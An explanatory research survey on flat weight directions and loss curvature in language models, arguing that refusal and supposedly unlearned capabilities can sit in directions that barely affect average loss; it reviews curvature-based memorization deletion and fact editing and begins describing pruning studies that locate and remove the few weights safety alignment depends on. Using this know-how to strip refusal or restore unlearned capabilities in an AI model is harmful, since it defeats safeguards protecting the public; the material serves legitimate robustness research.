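# Refusal and unlearned capabilities in nearly flat weight directions of language models

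## What is a flat weight direction, and why might it be taken to do nothing?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that scale and combine signals as they pass between layers of the network. Large models have billions of weights. Training sets these weights, and they store everything the model has learned, including French grammar, the boiling point of water, and the habit of refusing to help someone make a nerve agent.

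Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network works, and they would like to know what they can leave out of the explanation. Some combined changes to the weights hardly affect how well a model predicts text, so perhaps a description of the model need not mention them.

### Weights, loss and curvature

The N weights of a model form a list, θ, which is a point in a space with N dimensions, one per weight. Changing the model's weights moves the point. A weight direction is a fixed pattern of simultaneous changes, such as raising weight 1 by two units, lowering weight 7 by one and leaving the rest unchanged. The whole pattern can be applied in a larger or smaller amount. Most directions change many weights at once, so whether a direction matters is a different question from whether any single weight does.

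The loss L(θ) scores the model's errors on some chosen data, and lower is better. For language models the usual score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. General loss means this error averaged over ordinary text or ordinary tasks. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a short way downhill against it. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so what happens after a small change δ depends on how the loss bends:

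L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, an N-by-N table of second derivatives, and δᵀHδ is a single number that combines the table with the chosen change δ. The formula simplifies along certain directions, called the eigenvectors of H. A move of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ raises the loss by ½μt², so μ is the curvature in that direction. With μ = 200, a move of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss. With μ = 0.0002, the same move adds only 0.00000001, and adding 0.01 would take a move a thousand times longer, though the approximation often fails at that distance. A direction with high curvature is called sharp, and one along which the loss barely changes is called flat. A direction is always flat with respect to a particular loss, measured on particular data.

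Real networks have a few sharp directions and a great many flat ones. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the full Hessian of a small GPT-style model trained on a character puzzle made from Shakespeare. The largest eigenvalue is about 217, and most of the others are close to zero. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many to write out. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) instead measure the gradient at two nearby points on either side of the model, which gives the Hessian's effect on one direction at a time. From many such measurements, they estimate the spread of eigenvalues in models of up to about 100 billion weights.

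Granziol and Juarev's results complicate the picture above. They found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, measured on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The loss curves downward along those directions, so the model is not at a minimum of that loss. They call their plot of the eigenvalues only indicative, because they do not know what the model was trained on. They also tested a popular shortcut that treats each layer's curvature separately and ignores the terms that link layers. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the shortcut's error was about 94% as large as the quantity it was meant to approximate. The curvature of a direction that runs through several layers therefore cannot be calculated by adding up the curvature of each layer.

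In practice, many researchers replace H with the Fisher information matrix. Each entry of this matrix is the product of two components of the gradient of an output's log-probability, averaged over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's predictions. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) gives an equivalent form, minus the expected Hessian of the log-probability, which makes the substitution look reasonable. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that both matrices are expected Hessians of the same loss, but the Fisher matrix uses outputs drawn from the model's predictions, while H uses outputs from the data.

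*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measures how far a changed model's predictions have moved from the original's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The Hessian of that divergence at the original weights is exactly the Fisher matrix. So a direction with a small Fisher eigenvalue is one along which the model's predictions hardly change, on average, over the inputs in question. The "empirical Fisher" is a different quantity that is easier to compute. It uses the tokens in the data instead of the model's own predictions, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) warns that nothing guarantees that it captures useful information about curvature.

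### Exactly flat and nearly flat

Some directions are flat because different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. An attention head, the component that carries information between positions in a text, uses two matrices, W_V and W_O, that affect the output only through their product. Multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse leaves that product unchanged, so the output stays the same for every input. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) count the number of these free directions in each head as the square of the head's width, which is 4,096 for a common width of 64. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists further symmetries of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. One is reordering the heads, which is a jump to a different point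 in weight space and not a continuous movement along a flat direction.

Other weights can change freely because nothing uses them. A ReLU unit passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a unit that never switches on for any input under consideration, so its outgoing weights can take any value. Those weights would start to matter if a new input switched the unit on. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) describes many zero-curvature directions that global symmetries do not explain, and they disappear when GELU, a smooth function, replaces ReLU. Many language models use GELU or a similar function, so counts of exactly flat directions in ReLU networks may not apply to them.

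Outputs do change along nearly flat directions, but not by much on average. There is also no sharp boundary between these directions and the rest. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, studied small recurrent networks, image classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents, but no language models. In the recurrent networks, the eigenvalues fell from a few large ones into a broad mass near zero. Huang and colleagues count a direction as flat when its eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest one, and that fraction ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ across experiments. The number of flat directions in a network therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

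The same experiments show how much a network can change along such directions. The method takes a small step along flat directions, corrects any drift in the outputs with a few steps of ordinary training, and repeats. In an image classifier with 22 million weights, moving the weights by a total of 1.3% of their overall size reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, by less than 1%. Yet by one common measure, the network's internal representations became less similar to the original's than an untrained network's are. A recurrent network kept producing correct outputs on a memory task while its mechanism changed, and one altered version performed worse than the original when the researchers disturbed its internal state. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, networks whose outputs match on the test inputs can still behave differently under other conditions.

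### Refusal, fine-tuning, LoRA and unlearning

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, after which it will continue almost any document, including a recipe for explosives. They then teach it to refuse by training it further on conversations in which declining a harmful request scores better than answering it. Researchers usually report two numbers when they test how well refusal holds up under a change to the model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, and utility is its performance on ordinary tasks, mostly benchmark accuracy.

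Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand legal questions with good answers. Like the original training, it adjusts the weights in steps that reduce the loss, but it starts from weights that already work and usually moves them only a short distance. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns an addition BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. This addition is low-rank, which means its columns are all combinations of a few vectors. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas a rank-8 addition needs 65,536. *Interfaces and Modules* notes that the addition depends only on the product BA. Many pairs of B and A give the same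 product, so LoRA introduces exactly flat directions of its own.

Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities, such as expertise about dangerous pathogens, while keeping the rest. It uses a forget set, which covers what should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. A common method raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The aim is a weight change along a direction that is nearly flat for the retain loss and steep for the forget loss. To test whether the knowledge is really gone, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much of the capability returns, which is called a relearning test.

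### The argument for ignoring flat directions

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the fullest version of the argument in May 2024. Bushnaq and colleagues start from the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which is to use a network's weights and internal signals to recover the algorithm it runs. They argue that many weight settings run the same algorithm, so the differences between those settings are accidents of training and carry no information about it. Many parameters take no part in the computation and make it harder to interpret. A good description of the network should be the same for every equivalent setting, and they expect such a description to be easier to interpret, with fewer interactions between its parts. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) repeats the point with a simple example. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights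 out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the size of a single weight means little on its own.

How many parameters do take part? Bushnaq and colleagues borrow their measure from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the region, roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A single weight w with loss w² can range over an interval of length 2ε^½, so it contributes ½ to the exponent. A free weight can range as far as before however small ε gets, and contributes nothing. If every direction is either quadratic or completely free, the total is

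λ = ½(N − N_free)

where N_free is the number of free directions, and 2λ counts the parameters that do something. A direction along which the loss rises only as w⁴ contributes ¼, as Ji and colleagues also note.

When the loss is purely quadratic, λ is half the number of nonzero eigenvalues of H. Otherwise, counting eigenvalues can miss that changing two weights together raises the loss even though changing either alone does not. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a loss w₁²w₂² near the point where both weights are zero. The Hessian there is zero, so curvature alone would suggest 0 effective parameters, but the effective number is 1 because moving both weights away from zero raises the loss.

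Ordinary loss functions make λ hard to use on a real network. A trained model is often not at a minimum, as the negative eigenvalues above showed, and two models can have the same average loss while doing different things. Huang and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in a toy boat race. All ten of their agents had learned to go round the track. The researchers then moved the agents' weights to change their actions while holding constant a flawed score that rewards entering certain squares. The three agents that changed most ended up stepping on and off a single square, with no net progress round the track.

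Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which compares the changed model's outputs with the original model's outputs on the same inputs:

L_B(θ | θ*, D) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Here θ* is the original weights, f_θ(x) is the output on input x, and the sum runs over the n inputs in a dataset D, which in their paper is the training data. The original model is a minimum because it matches itself exactly. A changed model scores zero only if it gives the same output as the original on every input in D, which is a stricter condition than having the same average loss. For language models they suggest replacing the squared differences with the KL divergence, whose Hessian is again the Fisher matrix.

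The behavioural loss also shows where free directions come from. Its Hessian consists of products of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and each derivative is the activity of the sending unit times the sensitivity of the output to the receiving unit. If two sending units always have equal activity on D, raising the weight from one and lowering the weight from the other by the same amount leaves the output on D unchanged, which gives one free direction for every unit in the next layer. Something similar happens when later layers are insensitive to some combination of signals, although the loss may then still change at higher order. Groups of ReLU units that all switch on and off on the same inputs also create free directions, because a layer of such units does no more than a matrix multiplication.

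In a real network none of these coincidences is exact. Two units have almost equal activity, or a later layer almost ignores a signal. Bushnaq and colleagues think of a trained model as an algorithm plus some noise that nobody needs to interpret, so they stop short of the limit ε → 0 and measure the exponent at a finite loss scale. Twice that value is the effective parameter count at noise scale ε:

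N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε)

The paper's toy example has one weight and the loss L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, with c much smaller than 1. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, so the crossover is at a loss of order c⁴ (the paper mistakenly prints c^¼). Far below this loss, the quadratic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^½/c and the exponent is ½. Far above it, the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^¼ and the exponent is ¼, as if the quadratic term did not exist. In between, the exponent falls from ½ to ¼, passing ⅓ at the crossover. If c = 0.01, the crossover is at a loss of about 10⁻⁸. An analyst working at a noise scale of 10⁻⁴ then sees a region that extends to w ≈ 0.1. At the edge of that region, the quadratic term makes up only 1% of the loss, so it is negligible at this scale.

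A weak quadratic direction with no quartic term behind it can drop out almost entirely. For a quadratic loss, the estimate that Ji and colleagues use gives each direction a share of

½ · τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

where μ is its curvature, r is how far the weights may roam, and 1/τ plays the part of the tolerated loss. If τr² is 10,000, a direction with curvature 1 counts, after doubling, as 0.9999 of a parameter. One with curvature 10⁻⁶ counts as about 0.01.

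The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to make it is an unsolved problem. They suggest choosing ε to suit the research question. For several models trained on the same task from different random starts, for example, ε might be set to the typical difference between the models. This seems sensible for someone who wants to find the main algorithm, but less suitable for someone worried about a behaviour that makes up a very small part of the model's overall behaviour.

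*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, tried to put the programme into practice. Its method rewrites each layer's signals in new coordinates and discards two kinds of direction: those along which the signals hardly vary over the dataset (by default, only where the variance is below 10⁻¹⁵), and those along which they vary but have almost no influence on the next layer. These are directions in a layer's signals, not in its weights, but discarding one also removes the weights that read from it or write to it. The method helped on small test networks. In an image classifier, it found a single direction at each layer that accounted for nearly all of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles. On two small language models, GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, the new coordinates were no easier to interpret than a standard baseline. The researchers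 suspect the problem is their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against the degeneracy argument itself, and later methods that decompose weights input by input do not make that assumption.

A change to the weights that leaves the behavioural loss on D at exactly zero changes no output on D, so a description of what the model does on D can ignore it. It doesn't follow that a direction only nearly flat on general loss does nothing worth describing, though this is easy to assume. General loss is an average score, not a comparison of outputs, and it can stay almost constant while the outputs on a few rare inputs change completely.

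Bushnaq and colleagues raise a related worry that two signals that always agree on the training data might differ on new data, in which case the supposedly free weights would matter. They answer that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks weights that have no effect during training until a new signal can have no effect through them. This is a reasonable answer for weights that no training example uses, but it doesn't cover weights that the model needs for a small share of the examples, because training on those examples keeps restoring those weights.

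Refusal of harmful requests seems to depend on a small part of the weights, which researchers can remove with little loss of general ability. Capabilities that unlearning appeared to erase return after a little fine-tuning, which suggests that the weights still held much of them.

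## How can a behaviour matter and barely affect the average loss?

An average loss gives each kind of input a weight equal to its share of the data. Suppose that a fraction p of the inputs in a dataset call on some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, and the rest do not. The average loss is then

L(θ) = (1 − p) L_general(θ) + p L_behaviour(θ)

where L_behaviour is the average over the inputs that call on the behaviour, and L_general is the average over all the others. Taking second derivatives leaves the two fractions as they are, so the Hessians combine in the same way:

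H = (1 − p) H_general + p H_behaviour

If a weight direction has curvature a on the general inputs and b on the inputs that call for the behaviour, its curvature on the whole dataset is (1 − p)a + pb, where p is the fraction of inputs in the second group. When a is close to zero and p is small enough, the direction is nearly flat on average even if b is large.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a direction has curvature 10 on harmful requests and 0 on everything else. Moving the weights one unit along it raises the loss on harmful requests by ½ × 10 × 1² = 5, but raises the average loss by only 5/10,000 = 0.0005. A rise of 5 divides the probability of the correct token by e⁵, or about 148. The chance that the model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" might fall from 90% to 0.6%. The change in the average would be hard to notice. Researchers often report loss as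 perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, and an increase of 0.0005 would take a perplexity of 19.04 to 19.05.

The same dilution applies to slopes, so the argument holds even if the model isn't at a minimum. It also requires a to be small, which a small p doesn't guarantee. If the weights that produce refusals also help with grammar, moving them raises the loss on everything, and the direction is sharp on average however rare harmful requests are. The formula shows only that a behaviour can depend on flat directions, so experiments are needed to find out whether refusal does.

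### The dataset sets p

The fraction p is a property of the dataset, so the same direction in the same model can be flat on one dataset and sharp on another. The direction above has an average curvature of 1 on a set of conversations where one request in ten is harmful, and a curvature of 10 on the harmful requests alone. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, which contain no refusals, its curvature could be exactly 0. Researchers usually measure general loss on ordinary pretraining text, which is mostly web pages, books and code and rarely shows an assistant turning down a request.

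Refusals are also short. A language model's loss is an average over tokens, so p is a share of tokens. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a 30-token refusal, and a typical answer is 300 tokens long, p is about 1 in 100,000.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of the security of models that run on local devices, uses this dilution to explain how pruning can remove safety training. Pruning shrinks a model by deleting the weights that seem to matter least. Safety training is a tiny part of what the model learned, so a pruning method can delete the weights behind it as redundant, while the model still writes fluent text. The survey doesn't test this explanation.

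The effective parameter count from the previous section has the same weakness. With τr² = 10,000, a direction with average curvature 0.001 still counts as about 0.91 of a parameter, so an analyst would keep it. If harmful requests were one in ten million, the average curvature would be 0.000001 and the direction would count as 0.01 of a parameter, even though the model would refuse in the same way. Replacing the training loss with the behavioural loss doesn't help, because the behavioural loss is also an average over inputs. Outputs that change only on a fraction p of the inputs contribute to it in proportion to p.

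One way to avoid the problem is to specify two losses. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) defines a measure of how sharply one loss curves while training reduces another, and applies it to the transition from pretraining to fine-tuning.

### How training learns something so diluted

Training can move the weights along a direction even when the average loss hardly changes along it. For refusal, this is largely because developers teach it in a separate stage, on data with a much larger p. The rest may be due to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

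Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, studied this for rare words. They start with a toy problem in which each word k has its own weight w_k, loss ½w_k² and frequency π_k. The average loss is Σ π_k · ½w_k², and its Hessian is a diagonal matrix of the frequencies. This is the mixture formula with many behaviours instead of one. Plain gradient descent with step size α multiplies w_k by (1 − απ_k) at each step. With α = 1 and a frequency of 1 in 10,000, halving the weight takes about 6,900 steps. Increasing α doesn't solve this, because the steps for the most common words become unstable.

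Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the gradient of each weight by its recent size. In a simplified version that keeps only the sign of the gradient, word frequency cancels out, so the model learns rare words as fast as common ones. When Kunstner and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all of them. Training can therefore store something in a weight direction along which the average loss is nearly flat.

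They also derived the curvature for a simple classifier with one layer of weights. Once the model has learned to recognise examples of word k, the curvature for that word's weights is approximately

q(1 − q) π_k H̄ᵏ

where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct word on those examples, and H̄ᵏ depends only on their inputs. The result holds when there are many words and k is not too rare. At the start of training the curvature is the same for every word, so the link with frequency is something the model acquires.

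The factor q(1 − q) also matters for refusal. It equals 0.25 when q is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when q is 0.99. A model that refuses with near certainty may therefore have low curvature even on harmful requests, at least for very small moves, before any dilution by p. Since a real network has many layers, this is a reason to measure the curvature of refusal directly rather than assume that b is large.

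### Measuring curvature with K-FAC

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far of what flat directions contain. They sorted the components of a language model's weight matrices by curvature, deleted the flat ones and checked which abilities the model lost.

To do this they needed the curvature of millions of directions. Even for a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, the Fisher matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature. It relies on a simple fact about weight matrices. If a matrix W receives a vector of signals a and produces the output Wa, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, then the gradient with respect to W is g times a transposed. The exact Fisher matrix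 averages products that contain two entries of g and two of a. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ means every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. For a weight matrix of that size, G and A each have 16.8 million entries, few enough to store easily. To compute g, the researchers draw the next token from the model's own predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires, so they need no labels.

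If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then the weight direction uvᵀ is an eigenvector of the curvature estimate, with estimated curvature λμ. The eigenvalue μ measures how strongly typical inputs excite the signal v, and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the output along u. The direction uvᵀ is flat if few inputs excite v or if changes in the output along u hardly affect the loss.

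K-FAC underestimates the curvature of a rare behaviour because it counts the rarity twice. If only harmful requests excite v, and the loss is sensitive to u only on those requests, then μ and λ each contain a factor p. Their product contains p², whereas the exact Fisher curvature contains only p. With the numbers used earlier, the exact curvature is 0.001 and K-FAC's estimate is 0.0000001. K-FAC therefore ranks narrowly used components lower than their exact curvature would. This helps someone looking for such components, but a component that K-FAC ranks as flat may be sharper than its estimate suggests.

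K-FAC also introduces error by treating each matrix on its own. Granziol and Juarev's result on links between layers, described above, shows how much curvature this can miss. *LSVD* (2026), a paper on compressing models that handle images and text, reports that K-FAC overestimates curvature in some layers and underestimates it in others, which makes it risky to rank components from different layers together. Merullo and colleagues rank components only within a single matrix, so this problem affects their ranking less.

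### Sharp on one passage, flat on average

Language models can recite some passages from their training text word for word. Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. This makes sense because the model has to recognise one exact sequence and produce one exact continuation, and a small change to the relevant weights can stop it from doing so.

Merullo and colleagues argue that the relationship reverses when the loss is averaged over many examples. Each memorized passage has high curvature along its own distinct directions. A mechanism that nearly every input uses, such as the one that tracks sentence structure, has moderate curvature, but always along the same directions. If a thousand memorized passages each make up one millionth of the data, and each has curvature 10 along a direction of its own, the average curvature along each of these directions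 is 0.00001. A shared mechanism with curvature 0.1 on every input still averages 0.1, which is ten thousand times higher. Merullo and colleagues write that the individual sharp directions "largely cancel in the average", but Fisher curvature is never negative, so "diluted" would be more accurate.

They first checked this without changing the model. In OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public, they compared how strongly memorized and ordinary text excited different parts of the ranking. At the input to layer 22's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately, ordinary text excited the sharpest 10% of eigenvectors 26% more strongly than memorized text did. Memorized text excited the flattest half 23% more strongly than ordinary text did.

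### Deleting the flat components

To make the edit, Merullo and colleagues first collected G and A from about 20 million tokens of the model's training data. They rewrote each chosen weight matrix as a sum of components uvᵀ, each multiplied by a coefficient that measures how much of it the matrix contains. They kept enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60% of the total, set all the other coefficients to zero and converted the result back into a weight matrix. They edited the two MLP matrices that receive the incoming signals (the "gate" and "up" projections) in layers 23 to 25 of 32.

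The recitation test used 1,000 passages from the training data that the model could continue exactly, producing the next 48 tokens from the previous 64. Half of the passages were used to choose the settings and the other half for testing. The edit cut exact recitation on the test half from 99.9% to 3.4%. On 512 historical quotations that played no part in choosing the settings, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

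BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method used for comparison, learns which individual weights to switch off to raise the loss on a forget set. It did almost as well as removing K-FAC's flat components on the kind of passages it had trained on, leaving 6.0% of them intact, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. When BalancedSubnet suppressed a passage, the model often repeated the word "measure" over and over. The model with K-FAC's flat components removed usually wrote something sensible but different. It continued "The opposite of up is" correctly and could still recite the preamble to the US Constitution.

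Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | One example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the relevant article: 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% → 59.8% |
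| Arithmetic-heavy tasks | 66–74% | GSM8K, school maths problems: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% → 3.4% |

These ranges come from a selection of benchmarks, and some results in the appendices are worse. Accuracy on a multi-step arithmetic task fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of the original score. In one school maths problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before about the number of sheep in three cities, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam benchmark, the edited model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

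The results for facts fit the mixture formula best, because accuracy fell most on the rarer facts. The model's accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country, but dropped by 78% relative to the original on the rarest, such as who runs a company. The ordering by frequency is rough, since Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

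Arithmetic is harder to explain this way because numbers are common in text. The model may have memorized many individual sums, or precise calculation may need directions that little else uses. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and add that a flat component could be part of a sophisticated mechanism rather than a memory.

### How strong is this evidence?

The experiment is good evidence that directions with low average curvature carry real abilities, and that these tend to be abilities that only some inputs use. Deleting the low-curvature components removed a third of the model's ability at school mathematics. But together these components were not strictly flat. They held up to 40% of the estimated curvature of the six matrices, and deleting them raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, which adds about 0.18 to the average loss, some 360 times the 0.0005 in the worked example.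 Each component may have had almost no effect on its own, but a million changes that each add 0.0000002 to the loss add 0.2 in total.

Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit that uses no information about curvature. They deleted the smallest singular components of a weight matrix, which contribute least to the matrix. At a perplexity of 22.5, the model recited 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, almost the same as with K-FAC. They suspect that ranking components by singular value and by curvature gives largely the same order, but they did not test this directly. So for language models, the recitation figures alone don't show that curvature is what separates memory from reasoning.

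The evidence for using curvature is stronger in their image classifier, trained with random labels on 10% of its images. A model can only learn a random label by memorizing it. After the K-FAC edit, the model gave the memorized label for 3.5% of the randomly labelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular-value edit removed as much memorization, but recovered fewer true labels (58.9%) and hardly improved accuracy on new images (67.8%).

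Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the K-FAC edit "heavy-handed". The edit changed the ranking of likely next tokens on ordinary text more than BalancedSubnet did. When the researchers varied the position of their prompts, the average stretch of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim that the edit removes memories permanently, and they expect that further training could restore some of them.

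*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) gives further evidence that parts of a model that a benchmark doesn't depend on can hold memorized text. Removing attention heads that were redundant for a chosen benchmark substantially reduced recitation in GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, while performance on that benchmark held steady or improved. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced recitation even more, but it ruined the model, raising GPT-2-XL's perplexity from 10.1 to 146.8. The method doesn't measure curvature, and a whole head is a much cruder unit than a weight direction.

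### Writing into flat directions

Deleting components shows what was stored in them, but it noticeably raises general loss. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) instead wrote new information into directions in which general loss was flat, and checked whether anything else changed.

Before fine-tuning a model on a list of facts, the method uses K-FAC to estimate curvature on a reference dataset that represents the abilities to preserve. At each training step, it rewrites the gradient in terms of the components uvᵀ, removes the part along sharp components, and applies the rest. The model can then change only along directions that K-FAC ranks as flat for the reference data.

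Ikram and colleagues also account for the fact that a trained language model is usually not at a minimum. They replace the plain change in loss with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the change that is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. Its curvature is never negative for standard losses, and for a language model it equals the Fisher matrix. In a small five-layer image classifier, where they could calculate the exact Hessian, K-FAC gave a reasonably similar trade-off to the Hessian between learning a new task and keeping the old one. This is some reassurance about the approximation, although the classifier is very different from a language model.

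They then taught 3,000 facts from a standard set of questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They computed the curvature on Wikipedia text and changed one MLP matrix in each of five layers. When the prompt followed a question-and-answer format, the edited model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time, up from 2.1%. Without that format, it did so 57.4% of the time. Its score on the broad knowledge test MMLU stayed at 69.5%, while its score on the math test GSM8K rose from 73.5% to 76.0% and its score on a science exam fell from 58.0% to 55.0%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, the model learned fewer of them (46.8%) and its GSM8K score fell to 50.0%. As few as 100 reference samples were enough to preserve the model's abilities.

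A direction can thus be flat enough on general loss that moving along it barely changes most benchmark scores, and still determine what the model says about thousands of specific subjects. This follows from the mixture formula, because very few benchmark questions are about those subjects. Merullo and colleagues did find a drop in arithmetic, probably because their edit deleted everything the flat components already held, whereas fine-tuning adds only a modest amount to them. The two groups also changed different matrices.

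### The untested case of refusal

Refusal is a different behaviour from recitation and factual recall, and nobody appears to have deleted the flat components of a model trained to refuse and then measured its attack success rate. Merullo and colleagues' benchmarks, including those in the appendices, cover memory, facts, arithmetic and reasoning, but not harmful requests. Ikram and colleagues mention editing out harmful output as future work. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which builds on Merullo and colleagues' findings, is also about memorization.

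The closest work addresses a slightly different question. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates Fisher curvature on harmful requests alone, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety training concentrates in a few sharply curved directions. Both concern H_behaviour, so the sharpness they describe is compatible with flatness in the average loss. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that adding a vector to a model's internal signals broke refusal more often after the researchers removed the vector's sharp part, but this experiment changed the signals, not the weights.

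Refusal might well behave differently from recitation under Merullo and colleagues' edit. The loss on memorized passages curves sharply along many separate directions, but harmful requests of all kinds tend to get the same short apology. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares training on a fixed refusal, on a fixed but unrelated sentence, and on safe replies written for each prompt. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning to give one output regardless of the input. If many harmful requests rely on the same few directions, their curvatures add up along those directions instead of spreading out. With the numbers used above, the refusal direction has an average curvature of 0.001, a hundred times that of a single memorized passage.

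That figure assumes that the reference data contains harmful requests. If G and A come from pretraining text with almost no refusals, components that only refusal uses will rank near the bottom, no matter how many harmful requests share them. The same edit could therefore remove refusal if the statistics come from web pages but preserve it if they come from chat logs with enough harmful requests.

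## How few weights does refusal depend on?

Merullo and colleagues deleted flat components and then checked which abilities had gone. Most researchers who study refusal instead start by finding the weights it depends on, then delete them and check what else the model loses. The claim that these weights are few comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, which Meta released in 2023.

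They looked for parts of the model that matter a lot for one set of examples, the safety set, and little for another, the utility set. The safety set pairs harmful instructions with refusals that the 7B model had written. The utility set pairs ordinary instructions with good answers and leaves out anything related to safety. They sampled 128 examples for each calculation.

### Scoring single weights

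Wei and colleagues scored every weight separately, using two methods from research on pruning. (They call single weights "neurons", a word that usually means a unit with many weights.) The first method, SNIP, multiplies a weight by the slope of the loss with respect to it:

I(w) = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

Here L is the model's loss on an example's response. If a weight is 0.02 and the slope is 5, setting the weight to zero should change the loss by about 0.1. Taking the absolute value before averaging stops examples with opposite slopes from cancelling out.

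The second method, Wanda, ignores the loss. It multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the signal the weight reads:

I(W_ij) = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

X_j lists the values of input signal j over all the tokens in the responses, and ‖X_j‖ is the Euclidean norm of that list. A weight of 0.1 on a signal with norm 20 scores 2, so it outranks a weight of 0.5 on a signal with norm 2, which scores 1. Wanda estimates how much removing a weight would change its layer's output, without accounting for what later layers do with that output.

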